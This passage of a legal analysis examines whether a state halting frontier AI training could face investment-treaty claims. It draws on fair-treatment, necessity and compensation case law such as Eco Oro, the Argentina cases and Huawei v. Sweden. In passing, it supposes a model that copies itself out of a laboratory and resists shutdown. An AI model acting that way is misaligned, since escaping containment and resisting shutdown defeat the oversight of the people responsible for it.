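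| Infinito Gold v. Costa Rica | Open-pit mining | Canada–Costa Rica investment treaty, which refers to "principles of international law" | $394.8 million | Breach, by majority | 0 |
| Lone Pine v. Canada | Oil and gas activity, including fracking, under the St Lawrence | NAFTA, tied to the customary minimum | Over $103.6 million | No breach, by majority | 0 |
| Ascent Resources v. Slovenia | Fracking | Energy Charter Treaty, free-standing | €656.5 million | No breach, unanimous | 0 |

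The amounts claimed come from the Climate Litigation Database for Eco Oro, The Tico Times for Infinito, Mealey's *Canada Not Liable For Revocation Of River Fracking Permit, Tribunal Says* for Lone Pine, and Alliance News' *Ascent Resources up after Slovenian government's challenge rejected* for Ascent. UNCTAD's *Infinito Gold v. Costa Rica* lists a much lower figure for Infinito, $93.8 million.

None of these governments had to pay damages, but State H could not count on the same outcome. Eco Oro and Infinito won on FET but recovered nothing because they could not prove their losses, and neither had built its mine. A training centre that had already run for 14 months would have contracts and accounts to show a tribunal as evidence of its losses.

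### Colombia's unfinished boundary

Eco Oro, a Canadian company, had been exploring for gold at Angostura, in north-eastern Colombia, since the 1990s and received a concession there in 2007. The concession overlapped with the Santurbán páramo, a high moorland that stores water for the towns below. Colombia already had a legal duty to protect such moorland, but it had not mapped the páramo's boundary when it granted the concession.

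The government did not issue a map until December 2014, and that map placed about half of the concession inside the protected area. The government intended to let existing mining projects continue under certain conditions, but the Constitutional Court struck down that exemption in February 2016. In 2017 the court also struck down the map and gave the environment ministry a year to draw a new one. The ministry still had not finished when the arbitrators ruled in September 2021.

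Other parts of the government had meanwhile encouraged the company. Officials twice gave Angostura a special status for projects of national interest, and the mines minister told an industry conference in 2015 that "we need to make sure these projects happen". On 8 February 2016, the day the Constitutional Court announced its ruling against the exemption, President Santos urged Eco Oro to apply for its environmental licence so that Colombia could present the mine as a success story.

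Eco Oro then asked to delay submitting its mine plan until the new boundary was settled. The mining agency refused, so the company had to submit the plan by June 2018 or lose the concession, although nobody could tell it where it would be allowed to dig. The government was itself asking for eight more months to finish mapping the boundary.

The tribunal split two to one on both claims. Its president, Juliet Blanch, and Philippe Sands rejected the expropriation claim, with Horacio Grigera Naón dissenting. Blanch and Grigera Naón found that Colombia had breached FET, with Sands dissenting.

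Her position is easier to follow if the two claims are taken separately. On expropriation, the majority thought Colombia had adopted its protective measures in good faith and that they were proportionate, and it accepted the science behind the boundary as reasonable. On FET, the tribunal considered everything Colombia had done and failed to do over the years, and described this as "arbitrary vacillation and inaction". It also counted illegal mining against Colombia, which had stopped a licensed company while illegal miners were using mercury and explosives in the same area. The tribunal saw no evidence of effective action against them.

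The majority also found that Eco Oro legitimately expected to mine the whole concession, to be compensated if it lost its rights, and to have a predictable business environment. Sands objected that under the customary minimum standard an expectation must rest on a specific, almost contractual commitment, and that friendly remarks from ministers are not enough. He also called the majority inconsistent, because the tribunal had found when it decided the expropriation claim that Colombia gave Eco Oro no specific assurance. The majority answered that the expropriation rule referred to "reasonable investment-backed expectations", whereas FET involved only legitimate expectations.

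That is a fine distinction on which to rule against a state, especially since Eco Oro would have learned about the moorland and the risk of a ban if it had done proper research. The delay and the refused extension support the ruling better, because they would have been unfair even to a company that had expected strict environmental rules from the start.

The Eco Oro tribunal issued its final award on 15 July 2024, with another dissent by Grigera Naón (ICSID, 2024). Although Eco Oro had established a breach, the majority awarded no damages because the company had not proved that this particular breach caused it a loss.

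The ruling also does not bind other tribunals. In *Implications of Conflicting Governmental Priorities and Treaty Language*, Lu points to two more claims over the Santurbán ban, by Galway Gold and Red Eagle. Colombia won the Red Eagle case in 2024.

### An exception that did not bar compensation

Colombia also relied on an exception in its trade agreement with Canada, under which nothing in the agreement prevented a government from taking measures necessary to protect life or health, or to conserve natural resources, as long as they were not arbitrary or protectionist. Colombia argued that a government was not liable for measures covered by this exception. Canada told the tribunal the same thing, although the investor was Canadian.

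The arbitrators disagreed, reading the exception as allowing Colombia to keep its measures but not as freeing it from paying compensation for them. They pointed out that the agreement's annex on expropriation stated expressly when a measure would not count as expropriation, while the exception did not mention compensation. They also cited *Bear Creek v. Peru*, in which another tribunal had read an identical clause the same way.

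On this reading, the exception seems to serve no purpose. The agreement allowed tribunals to award only money or the return of property, and a state ordered to return property could pay instead. Colombia could therefore have kept its ban in force without any exception. The two governments that wrote the clause also agree on its meaning, which is a fair reason to accept their interpretation.

Even so, the ruling is a warning to anyone, including the drafters of a halt agreement, who hopes a general public-safety exception will protect an AI halt. State H could not raise this defence anyway, because its 1990s treaty contains no such exception.

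### Costa Rica, Quebec and Slovenia

Infinito Gold, also Canadian, spent years trying to open a mine at Las Crucitas, near Costa Rica's border with Nicaragua. Its local subsidiary received a concession in 2002. Two years later the constitutional court found that the concession violated the right to a healthy environment because no environmental assessment had been done first, according to the Universidad de Buenos Aires' *Infinito Gold Ltd. c. Costa Rica*. The government issued a new concession in 2008 and declared the mine to be in the national interest. Environmental groups challenged the new concession in court, and judges annulled it too.

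By then the legislature had banned open-pit mining. In 2012 the environment ministry applied the ban to the project, so Infinito could not correct the faults in its concession and try again. The tribunal held that Costa Rica had breached FET by enacting the ban and applying it in this way, according to the part of the award reproduced by OGEL, an energy law journal. Arbitrator Brigitte Stern wrote a separate opinion.

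The tribunal in Infinito Gold v Costa Rica found no denial of justice in the Costa Rican courts. According to the government's summary in The Tico Times' *Costa Rica doesn't need to pay mining company, international court rules* (2021), the tribunal faulted Costa Rica for not having "considered" how the ban would affect the company. IISD's *The ICSID tribunal in Infinito Gold v Costa Rica upholds several claims* reports that the arbitrators found the damages too speculative because Infinito might never have obtained a valid concession, even without the ban.

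In 2011 Quebec passed a law that ended oil and gas activity in part of the St Lawrence River and cancelled existing permits without compensation. Lone Pine, a company registered in the United States but headquartered in Canada, held an interest in one of the permits through a contract with a Canadian company. It argued that the law was arbitrary. CQDE, a Quebec environmental law group that welcomed the award, notes that the ban followed public consultations and research into the particular risks to the river (CQDE, 2022).

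The majority in Lone Pine's case found neither expropriation nor a breach of fair and equitable treatment. It held that refusing compensation was not "inherently unjust", and David Haigh dissented on that point. In *Partial Dissenting Opinion of Arbitrator David R. Haigh K.C.* (2022), he accepted that Lone Pine itself may have become ambivalent about arguing that the refusal was unjust. An AI developer bringing a similar claim would be unwise to leave its position so unclear.

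In the most recent case, the British company Ascent Resources, which had invested in the Petišovci gas field, sued Slovenia over a series of regulatory measures, including a 2022 ban on fracking. On 7 July 2026 the tribunal unanimously accepted jurisdiction and rejected every claim, according to Ascent Resources' *ICSID Tribunal issues Final Award*. It ordered the claimants to pay €3 million towards Slovenia's costs. By November insurance had covered half of that and the rest was in settlement talks, according to Ascent Resources' *Operational and corporate update*, in which the company also warned that its suspended shares could lose their stock market listing in January 2027.

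Ascent's announcement that Slovenia won is evidence that a fracking ban can survive a claim under a free-standing FET clause, but it does not give the tribunal's reasons.

### What separated the wins from the losses

Quebec passed one law, and companies knew at once what they had lost. In Colombia, by contrast, ministries and courts gave different answers for years, and the mining agency kept charging Eco Oro fees until July 2016 for land that the government had put off limits on its own map. A company can plan around a clear ban, even a severe one, by selling its equipment or moving elsewhere.

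Scientific evidence can show that a ban is rational, and it helped Colombia defeat the expropriation claim, but it did not excuse Colombia for taking so long to settle where the ban applied. Similarly, the problem in Costa Rica was how the ban affected a company whose concession had failed partly because of the government's own mistakes, rather than the general case for banning open-pit mines.

Specific promises usually strengthen a claim, but Eco Oro won without one. That is unusual, and Sands's dissent gives later tribunals an argument for not following the decision. The lack of a hearing matters more when a regulator shuts down a single plant than when a parliament passes a general law, because the regulator is expected to listen to the plant's owner, while parliaments do not normally hear every company affected.

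These four cases are too few to prove a rule, but they suggest that State H would be most at risk of breaching fair and equitable treatment if it hesitated, changed its explanation or left the developer uncertain. A strict halt ordered promptly and on clear terms would carry less risk.

### Promises to data-centre investors

A developer facing a halt would search every grant, permit and ministerial speech for a commitment. A speech is the weakest of these sources. If State H's investment minister said the country wanted to lead the world in AI, most tribunals would regard this as ordinary promotion. A written promise not to restrict training would carry far more weight, as under *Methanex*.

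A subsidy does not imply that the subsidised activity will always stay legal. A grant towards the cost of a building gives its owner little reason to expect more than the grant itself. But the grant's terms might change that. If State H had paid on condition that the centre trained frontier models for five years, the halt would force the developer to break that condition. State H would then look plainly unfair if it asked for the money back.

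*Micula v. Romania* (2013) shows how an incentive scheme can support a claim. Romania had offered ten years of tax and customs advantages to companies that invested in poor regions, and two Swedish brothers built food factories there. Romania withdrew most of the advantages about four years early so that it could join the European Union. The tribunal accepted that Romania had a good reason, but a majority still found that Romania had defeated the brothers' legitimate expectations. A tribunal might reach the same conclusion if State H argued that a halt agreement had left it no choice.

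An operating licence usually gives the holder only the right to operate under its conditions and the general law. State H could reduce the risk further by reserving the right in the licence to suspend training after a capability finding. A developer that accepted this condition could hardly claim that it expected never to be stopped, though it could still object to how State H used the power.

A state faces more risk when its ministries contradict each other. In *MTD v. Chile* (2004), one government body approved a Malaysian company's plan to build a new town, although the site was zoned for farming and planning officials would not change that. The tribunal held that Chile could not invite an investment that went against its own policy. If State H's investment ministry courted frontier developers while its diplomats negotiated a halt agreement, a developer would cite both as evidence that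 the state had acted inconsistently.

The date of each statement also matters, as it did for the investments that Germany had to compensate. An AI developer replaces its chips every few years, so a promise made after the developer finished the building could still support a claim for chips it bought later.

### Years of public warnings

State H would reply that everyone in the industry knew a halt was possible. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A year later, at a summit in Seoul, these companies and others promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds set in advance. A developer that made this promise would find it awkward to argue that no reasonable company could have expected a government to demand the same.

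The tribunal in *Philip Morris v. Uruguay* expected cigarette makers to foresee stricter rules, and a tribunal could treat an AI developer similarly. The developer would have a somewhat stronger claim, because countries had regulated tobacco for decades before Uruguay acted, while no country has a long record of halting AI training. The developer could also learn little from a general warning about when a halt might come, how long it might last or which models it would cover.

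The developer could also point out that State H had heard the same warnings when it approved the centre. In *Eco Oro*, the majority faulted Colombia for granting a mining concession on moorland that it knew it had a duty to protect. If State H welcomed frontier training despite the known dangers, and without reserving any power to stop it, a tribunal might decide that both sides had taken the risk.

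The warnings would probably defeat an argument that the developer expected to train without interruption. They would be a much weaker defense to a complaint about procedure, because a company does not, by predicting regulation, agree to an unexplained order or to a halt that continues after the reason for it has ended.

### A halt that outlasts its finding

Suppose that in the fifth month of the 18-month halt, independent reviewers discover that the model behind the capability finding had been trained on the test problems, and they reverse the finding. State H keeps the halt in force for the remaining 13 months.

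The reversal would not make the original order unfair. Canada won *Chemtura* even though a review board had criticised its original assessment. If State H had good grounds to trust the finding when it acted, a tribunal would probably accept the first five months of the halt. It would also allow officials some time, perhaps a few weeks, to study the review and decide what to do.

State H might want to keep the centre closed longer while someone repeated the test, since a flaw in the test does not prove that the model is safe. That would be reasonable if the state set a date for the new test and used the result. A halt that ran for 13 months with no new test and no decision would look much more like Colombia's failure to finish its map. It would also fit Schreuer's first sign of arbitrariness, because the developer would be losing money for no apparent purpose.

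The government could instead offer a new reason, such as progress by a rival model abroad. FET does not forbid a government to change its reasons, but the new one would need its own evidence, and the developer should have a chance to answer it. If internal messages suggested that the officials' real motive was to give a domestic laboratory time to catch up, State H would be at serious risk of losing. Canada lost *S.D. Myers* over a similar motive.

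The halt agreement itself might cause the delay. If it allowed State H to lift the halt only after a vote of all the parties, and the vote took six months, State H would argue that it could not have acted sooner. *Micula* suggests that this would not be a complete defence. A tribunal might still be more lenient if State H had asked for the vote immediately and allowed the centre to do other work in the meantime. The problem would not arise if the agreement made halts lapse automatically once reviewers reversed a finding.

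A tribunal that upheld only the later part of the claim should limit damages to losses caused by the extra months. The developer would have to separate those losses from the ones it would have suffered anyway, and Eco Oro failed at a similar task.

### Steps that would make a halt order harder to attack

State H could write most of the following steps into its halt law before anyone reached a capability trigger:

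- Publish the definition of the trigger and the test method, so that no developer learns of the standard only after failing it.
- Give one authority the power to order, change and lift halts, and tell other ministries to refer investors to it. This reduces the risk of conflicting answers.
- Attach a written warning about possible halts to every grant, permit and letter of support for a frontier training centre.
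- Hear the developer before the order takes effect or, in an emergency, within days of a short initial stop.
- Give written reasons that cover the particular site, including why State H rejected a narrower measure such as a cap on computing power.
- State exactly what the developer may still do, for example whether it may run existing models, fine-tune them or rent out its chips.
- Extend the developer's own deadlines for as long as the halt lasts, including those in its licence and grant agreements. The refusal to do this was one of the worst facts against Colombia.
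- Apply the halt equally to domestic and state-backed laboratories, and look for unlicensed training elsewhere. A government that stops only the company that obeys the law invites the criticism Colombia received over illegal mining.
- Set dates for independent review, and make the halt end automatically unless the authority renews it with fresh reasons.

Some of these steps conflict with secrecy. A full test report might explain how to reproduce a dangerous ability, and State H could reasonably refuse to publish it. The state could still give the developer a summary and let a few security-cleared experts examine the rest on the developer's behalf. If State H withheld everything, the developer could not contest the finding, and the arbitrators would have little basis for deciding whether the danger was real.

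## National security exceptions and the necessity defence

A government that has breached fair and equitable treatment (FET) can sometimes avoid liability if it acted to protect national security. Some investment treaties contain an exception for essential security interests, and customary international law has a separate defence of necessity for emergencies. Unlike the police powers rule, both can be used as defences against the developer's FET claim.

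State H's treaty with Singapore has no security exception, so State H could plead only necessity. Governments with newer treaties often have both defences.

### How the two defences differ

Under the usual view, a treaty's protections do not apply to a measure that falls within its security exception, so there is no breach to excuse. The scope of the exception depends on its wording. The 1991 treaty between the United States and Argentina exempts measures "necessary" to protect essential security interests. A 1998 treaty between India and Mauritius exempted any action "directed to" protecting them, which is easier to show. A self-judging clause exempts whatever the state itself "considers necessary".

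Necessity excuses a breach that the state has committed. A state can plead it under almost any treaty, but the conditions are strict. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body that codifies customary law, set them out in 2001:

- A grave and imminent peril threatens an essential interest.
- The measure is the only way to protect that interest.
- The measure does not seriously harm an essential interest of the other states concerned or of the international community.
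- The state did not contribute to the emergency.

Necessity excuses a state only while the emergency lasts. The International Law Commission left open whether a state that proves necessity must still compensate the investor for its losses.

### The split over Argentina's crisis

In January 2002, during an economic collapse, Argentina ended the peso's one-to-one peg to the dollar, converted gas companies' dollar tariffs into pesos at the old rate, and froze them. The peso lost more than two thirds of its value within months, and American shareholders sued under the 1991 treaty. *Huawei Strikes Back* (Du, 2022) counts at least 16 investment cases about national security measures, ten of them against Argentina. Five of the best known ended as follows.

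| Case | Did Argentina's defence succeed? | Damages | What happened to the award |
|---|---|---:|---|
| CMS (2005) | No | $133.2 million | Damages stood |
| LG&E (2006) | Yes, for about 17 months | $57.4 million | Stood |
| Enron (2007) | No | $106.2 million | Damages annulled in 2010 |
| Sempra (2007) | No | $128.3 million | Annulled in 2010 |
| Continental Casualty (2008) | Yes, for most of the claim | $2.8 million | Stood |

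*CMS* and *LG&E* concerned the same tariff measures, and one arbitrator, Francisco Rezek, sat on both tribunals. The *CMS* tribunal thought the crisis was severe but short of total collapse, that Argentina had other options, and that Argentina's own policies had contributed to the crisis. The *LG&E* tribunal thought that Argentina had to act quickly and across the whole economy, and that nobody had proved it was to blame.

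The tribunals also disagreed about how the treaty exception relates to the customary necessity defence. The *CMS* tribunal read the customary conditions into the exception, so Argentina had to show that its measures were the only way to address the crisis. In 2007, an annulment committee called this an error, because the treaty's protections do not apply to a measure covered by the exception, and so there is no breach for necessity to excuse. But the committee could not annul the award for that error, and Argentina still owed the money. The *Continental Casualty* tribunal treated the two defences separately. Under the exception, it asked only whether Argentina had a reasonable alternative that would have worked as well.

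The *CMS* tribunal said that Argentina would have had to compensate the investor even if its necessity plea had succeeded. The *LG&E* tribunal held that investors had to bear their own losses from 1 December 2001 to 26 April 2003, and that Argentina was liable only outside those dates. If a tribunal followed *LG&E* in a case about an AI halt, an emergency of that length would cover nearly all of State H's 18 months.

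The annulment committee's distinction could resolve this disagreement. A state owes no compensation for a measure that falls within an exception, because it has not breached the treaty, but it may owe compensation for a breach that necessity excuses. However, the *Eco Oro* tribunal held that Colombia could owe compensation for a measure covered by an environmental exception, and another tribunal could read a security exception the same way.

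### Clauses that leave the decision to the state

Argentina argued that it alone could judge what its security required. The tribunals disagreed, because the security clause in the 1991 treaty did not contain the words "it considers". If a clause contains those words, arbitrators have less to review, but they may still check whether the state is acting in good faith.

In 2019, a World Trade Organization panel ruled on Ukraine's complaint that Russia was blocking its goods in transit. The panel required a plausible link between the restrictions and Russia's security interests. It also decided for itself whether there was a "war or other emergency in international relations", as the trade rule requires. Many investment treaties copy that phrase. Under such a treaty, a government that halted AI training would have to show that a dangerous model had created an international emergency. This would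 be easier to show if many states had agreed to respond together.

Some American trade agreements give arbitrators even less discretion. A footnote in the agreement with South Korea says that if a state invokes the security exception, the tribunal "shall find that the exception applies". If the US government halted training at Anthropic and SK Telecom sued over its shares, this footnote would probably end the case. In *Seda v. Colombia* (2024), a tribunal relied on a similar provision to dismiss an American claim over a property development.

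However, a government could use the same footnote to protect a domestic laboratory from foreign competition. Investors would then have no neutral forum where they could prove the real motive, although such a forum is much of what the treaty was meant to give them.

### One cancelled satellite contract, two results

In 2005 Devas, an Indian start-up, agreed to lease satellite capacity from Antrix, the commercial arm of India's space agency. In February 2011 the government decided to cancel the contract, saying it needed the radio spectrum for the armed forces and for civilian uses such as railways. Devas's Mauritian shareholders sued under India's treaty with Mauritius. Deutsche Telekom, which owned about a fifth of Devas through a Singapore subsidiary, sued under India's treaty with Germany.

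In *Devas v. India* (2016), a majority of the arbitrators accepted the military part of India's explanation for the cancellation. They held that it only had to be "directed to" protecting essential security, and they were reluctant to second-guess the armed forces. But they did not accept that railways and other civilian services were a matter of essential security. They estimated that the military needed 60 per cent of the spectrum and held India liable for the other 40 per cent. The shareholders later won $111 million plus interest. David Haigh, who also dissented in *Lone Pine*, disagreed with the majority about the security defence.

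The *Deutsche Telekom* tribunal rejected the defence altogether in 2017. India's treaty with Germany covered restrictions only "to the extent necessary", and the arbitrators gave India some deference but examined necessity themselves. They were not persuaded that India had to cancel the whole contract to meet its military needs, especially since it had also given civilian reasons. India had to pay $93.3 million plus interest.

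The difference in wording explains part of the split, but the arbitrators also viewed the same evidence differently. A government that halts AI training for several reasons would face the same uncertainty. Suppose State H acted partly to prevent a catastrophe and partly because the centre was straining its power grid. One tribunal might reduce the damages, while another might treat the second reason as a sign that the first was weak. It would also be harder to put a percentage on the security motive than in *Devas*, because the tribunal there could divide a band of spectrum, while a halt to frontier training at State H's only centre can't be divided in the same way.

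A tribunal can defer to a state's security decision even when the state does not rely on an exception. In *Global Telecom v. Canada* (2020), an Egyptian company wanted to convert its non-voting shares in a Canadian mobile operator into voting shares. Canada blocked the conversion on national security grounds, and the company lost its treaty claim. The tribunal gave Canada's security decision significant deference, according to White & Case's *National security implications in ISDS vis-à-vis AI regulation*. But Canada had only stopped a foreign company from gaining more control, and a tribunal might be less deferential to an order that shut a working business.

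### Huawei's exclusion from Swedish 5G

Sweden's dispute with Huawei is closer to an AI halt, because Sweden restricted a technology for fear of future harm. Huawei, a Chinese manufacturer of telecoms equipment, had worked in Sweden for about 20 years and supplied all the main mobile operators. On 20 October 2020 the Swedish telecoms regulator, PTS, set the conditions for an auction of 5G licences that run until the end of 2045. Operators could not use new equipment from Huawei or ZTE, another Chinese supplier, in the central functions of their 5G networks. If they reused older infrastructure for those functions, they had to remove the two companies' products from it by 1 January 2025.

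Huawei's *Request for Arbitration* (2022) describes a sudden change of policy. In May 2020 PTS had told operators that the security authorities had not excluded any supplier. One bidder asked again on 3 September and heard that nothing had changed. On 30 September the security police and the armed forces recommended excluding Huawei. The bidders had from 5 to 9 October to comment on the recommendation. Huawei complains that it never had a chance to respond and did not see the reports at the time.

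Huawei brought an ICSID claim in January 2022 under a 1982 treaty between China and Sweden. It alleges indirect expropriation, a breach of fair and equitable treatment, and discrimination in favour of Swedish companies. The treaty does not expressly guarantee national treatment, so Huawei relies on the treaty's most-favoured-nation clause to invoke the guarantee in Sweden's 1994 treaty with Hong Kong.

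An AI developer could make several of the arguments Huawei makes against Sweden. Sweden had promoted 5G for years, and in 2018 its prime minister joined other Nordic leaders in promising to make the region a world leader in the technology. Huawei argues that Sweden could have chosen milder technical measures, never identified a specific threat and had no record of a security incident involving the company. Even the chief executive of Ericsson, Huawei's Swedish rival, criticised the ban.

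Huawei estimated that it would lose 5.2 billion kronor (about €520 million) in revenue between 2021 and 2025, and said its full losses would be considerably larger. But its loss on those sales would be smaller than the revenue, because Huawei also avoided the cost of making and installing the equipment.

Sweden raised two objections to jurisdiction, according to ICSID's *Procedural Order No. 3* (2023). It argued that the treaty did not protect Chinese investors who held their investments indirectly, as Huawei held its Swedish subsidiary through a Dutch company, and that Huawei had never had a right to supply 5G networks. The tribunal refused to hear these objections separately because they overlapped with the merits (Law360's *ICSID Denies Sweden’s Request To Bifurcate Huawei’s 5G Ban Claim* (2023)). State H could make an objection similar to the second, arguing that the developer owned a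 building and chips but had no right to train its next model. An operating licence that expressly allowed frontier training would weaken that argument.

### What the Swedish courts accepted

Huawei also challenged the ban in Sweden. The administrative court in Stockholm ruled against it in June 2021, reasoning that only the security police and the military had a full picture of the threats to the country (The Jordan Times' *Swedish court confirms Huawei 5G ban*). The appeal court also ruled against the company a year later (Euronews (2022)).

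The appeal court found enough evidence to assume that the Chinese state could pressure Huawei through China's intelligence law and trade unions, and that this could harm Sweden's security, according to Sveriges Domstolar (2022). It did not require proof that Huawei had spied. It added that American trade restrictions might stop Huawei from delivering equipment that Swedish networks needed. An AI halt would rest on a similar prediction, but governments would have less experience to base it on than they have with states using companies to spy.

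Arbitrators may be less deferential than the Swedish courts. In ICSID's *Procedural Order No. 6* (2024), the tribunal said that international law, not EU law, would determine how much deference it owed Sweden. It allowed the European Commission to file a written submission on EU rules for 5G security but noted that the Commission was not neutral, because it had already called Huawei a higher risk than other suppliers. A body that had declared a capability trigger might face the same criticism if it later supported State H in an arbitration.

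The 1982 treaty appears to contain no security exception, so Sweden would have to plead necessity or argue that the ban was fair given the risk. It would have trouble proving necessity because it gave operators more than four years to remove old equipment, and a state facing an imminent peril would not normally wait that long. The same delay helps Sweden show that the ban was proportionate. Du expects Huawei to face an "uphill battle".

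The tribunal heard the case in London from 25 November to 5 December 2024, and the last submissions, on costs, were due by 20 June 2025 (ICSID's *Procedural Order No. 8* (2024)). Its president, Gabrielle Kaufmann-Kohler, also presided over *Deutsche Telekom v. India*. In 2026 White & Case still described the case as ongoing, and as of early December no award is publicly known.

### The disputes over Nexperia and Hikvision

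Two more Chinese companies have threatened claims over security measures. In September 2025 the Dutch government used an emergency supply law, the Goods Availability Act, against Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. The government alleged that production assets, money and intellectual property were improperly leaving Nexperia. The minister suspended the order that November, but separate court proceedings continued. According to White & Case, Nexperia had an interim chief executive and most of its shares were in a trust. Wingtech has given notice of a dispute under the treaty between China and the Netherlands.

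Wingtech may have a stronger expropriation claim than an AI developer under a halt order would, because it has lost control of a company, even though that company is still operating. The developer would keep control of its centre but could not fully use it.

Canada's order against Hikvision is more like a halt. In June 2025 the government told the Chinese surveillance camera maker to stop all operations in Canada, because Chinese law could oblige it to help China's security agencies. Hikvision challenged the order in Canada's Federal Court and threatened a treaty claim. That claim may have difficulty reaching the merits, because the Canada–China treaty excludes from arbitration any decision on whether to permit an investment under a national security review. Hikvision would have to argue that this exclusion covers new investments but not the closure of an existing business.

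In White & Case's survey, which covers events up to April 2026, both disputes were still threats and not arbitrations.

### Whether the danger from AI is imminent

If tribunals can treat an economic crisis as a threat to essential security, they would probably accept that preventing a catastrophe caused by AI is an essential interest. State H would find it harder to show that the catastrophe was imminent.

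In 1997, the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's plea of necessity for stopping work on a system of Danube dams that it had agreed to build with Czechoslovakia. Hungary feared that the dams would damage drinking water and wildlife. The court accepted that protecting the environment could be an essential interest. But it said that a distant danger can count as imminent only if it is "certain and inevitable", and that Hungary had shown only that the damage might happen.

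Most people who fear an AI catastrophe think it is possible or likely, not certain, and a capability finding would not show that disaster must follow, or when. State H would probably fail the court's test unless it had more direct evidence, such as a model that had already copied itself out of a laboratory and resisted attempts to shut it down.

A treaty exception would make the halt easier to defend. The *Continental Casualty* tribunal said a government need not wait for total collapse before protecting its security. Under a self-judging clause, State H might only have to show that it genuinely feared a catastrophe and that the halt was a plausible response.

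### A danger that every state shares

If State H halted training while developers in other countries carried on, its order might do little to reduce the danger. The developer would argue that the halt could not be the "only way" to protect State H because it gave no protection at all. State H could answer that argument if all the leading AI countries had agreed to halt. The developer might still claim that closing one more centre made no difference, but every party to the agreement could face the same claim. If tribunals accepted it each time, no collective halt could qualify for the necessity defence. A sensible tribunal would judge the joint measure as a whole, although no tribunal has yet had to decide this.

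State H would have less trouble with the condition about harm to other states. People in Singapore would face the same catastrophe, and one company's lost profits are not an essential interest of its home state. If Singapore had refused to join the halt agreement because it thought the danger was exaggerated, the developer could cite the refusal as evidence that the risk was lower than State H claimed, but the refusal would not prove that the halt seriously harmed Singapore.

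### Milder measures, and the option of paying

Under customary law, the necessity defence fails if the state had another lawful way to protect itself, even a more expensive or less convenient one. The developer could suggest alternatives such as capping computing power or placing inspectors inside the centre. State H would have to explain why each would fail. For example, if inspectors could not tell a dangerous training run from a safe one, a full stop might be the only reliable option.

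The developer could also argue that State H should have halted the centre and paid for the loss. The emergency might explain why State H had to stop the training, but not why it refused to pay. Argentina could cite its collapsing economy as a reason for not paying. A wealthy State H could not, though it might argue that governments would never agree to a worldwide halt if they had to compensate the whole industry.

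To defend against an FET claim, State H would have to show that the emergency justified the particular unfairness. For example, an immediate danger might excuse denying the developer a hearing for a few days, but hardly for 18 months.

### A government that promoted the industry

State H licensed the centre and may have offered grants or cheap power to attract it. The developer could argue that the government thereby contributed to the danger. The International Law Commission says in its commentary on the necessity rule that a state's contribution defeats the defence only if it is substantial rather than incidental.

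On that test, much would depend on where the dangerous model came from. If developers had trained it in another country, State H's support for one centre would probably be too remote. If it came from the centre itself, and State H had waived safety checks to win the investment, necessity would be much harder to plead. Because this condition concerns only the state's conduct, the developer could benefit from a danger it had created, though a tribunal could take the developer's responsibility into account when it set damages.

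A state can usually invoke a treaty exception even if it contributed to the emergency. A security clause in a halt agreement could therefore help a government that had promoted AI, provided the clause also covered claims under that government's older investment treaties.

In the worked case, State H would probably fail to prove necessity, because the timing of the danger is uncertain and the state could have halted the centre and paid compensation. If the defence succeeded, it would last only as long as the danger. If reviewers reversed the capability finding in the fifth month, State H could not rely on necessity for the remaining 13 months without new evidence of an emergency. It might also owe compensation for the first five months.

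## How compensation for a halted project is calculated

If State H's defences fail, the tribunal has to decide how much State H owes the developer. The amount depends mainly on how the arbitrators value the training centre and on what would have happened to it if State H had kept its treaty promises.

### Full reparation and the price of a lawful expropriation

In 1922 Poland took over a German-owned nitrate factory at Chorzów. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, ruled on the case in 1928 and held that a state that breaks international law must undo the effects as fully as it can. Investment tribunals still apply this rule, known as full reparation. They compare the investor's actual position with the one it would probably have been in without the breach, and order the state to pay the difference.

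A government that expropriates lawfully owes only the compensation that the treaty sets. Australia's treaty with Pakistan, for example, sets it at the market value of the investment immediately before the expropriation, or the plan for it, became public knowledge. That date prevents a government from lowering the compensation by announcing the expropriation in advance. If the tribunal cannot readily establish the market value, the treaty requires it to consider factors such as the capital invested, depreciation and replacement value.

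The two measures often produce the same sum, because an investor that loses everything has lost the market value of its investment. They can differ if the investment gains value after the state takes it. In *ADC v. Hungary* (2006), a case about terminals at Budapest airport, the tribunal used the higher value at the date of its award because the expropriation had been unlawful. A frontier developer would probably prefer an earlier date, since its chips lose value every year.

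Treaties rarely say how to compensate for a breach of fair and equitable treatment, so tribunals usually apply full reparation to such breaches as well. State H would then owe only for the loss its unfair conduct caused, which may be much less than the total cost of the halt.

### Market value and money spent

Market value is the price that a willing buyer would pay a willing seller if both were well informed and neither had to make a deal. Since few buyers want a project that a government has just stopped, tribunals usually have to estimate it. For a business with predictable income, valuers generally use discounted cash flow (DCF). They forecast how much cash the project will produce each year after costs, then reduce each amount because money that arrives later is worth less and may never arrive at all:

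Value = C₁/(1 + r) + C₂/(1 + r)² + … + Cₙ/(1 + r)ⁿ

Here C₁ is the net cash in the first year, Cₙ is the net cash in the last year, and r is the discount rate. At a rate of 12 per cent, $112 million due in one year is worth $100 million today, and the same amount due in ten years is worth about $36 million. Riskier projects have higher discount rates and therefore lower values.

The main alternative is to repay what the investor spent, minus anything it can recover by selling what is left. This method relies on receipts instead of forecasts, which makes the amount claimed harder to inflate. But it doesn't account for how well the project was going, so a company that found a rich gold deposit would receive the same as one that spent as much and found nothing.

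### Projects that never earned anything

A project halted before it opens has no accounts from which to forecast its income. The tribunal in *Tethyan Copper v. Pakistan*, a dispute over an unbuilt mine, reviewed how earlier tribunals had handled this. According to ICSID's *Award* (2019), arbitrators should use discounted cash flow (DCF) analysis only if they are convinced that the project would have opened and made a profit, and that they can calculate the profit with reasonable confidence. The investor has to prove that it suffered a loss, but can prove the amount with less certainty.

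Mining companies have sometimes met this test because metals sell on world markets and engineers can measure what is in the ground. In *Gold Reserve v. Venezuela* (2014), the tribunal used DCF to value a gold mine that had never operated. In *Crystallex v. Venezuela* (2016), the tribunal accepted that another unopened gold mine would have been profitable but valued it using the company's share price and comparisons with similar firms.

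Other investors have failed to recover projected profits. The tribunal in *Khan Resources v. Mongolia* (2015) thought it far from certain that the company's uranium mine would have reached production, and valued the project using offers that buyers had made for it. In *Bear Creek v. Peru* (2017), local opposition made it doubtful that a silver mine could have opened. The company claimed $522 million, and the tribunal awarded it about $18 million, based on what it had spent.

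The tribunal in *Rusoro v. Venezuela* (2016) listed conditions under which DCF works well, and said that all or a significant part of them should be present:

- The business has a record of financial performance.
- It has reliable forecasts, ideally from a detailed plan that its managers wrote before the dispute and an independent expert checked.
- Its future prices are reasonably certain.
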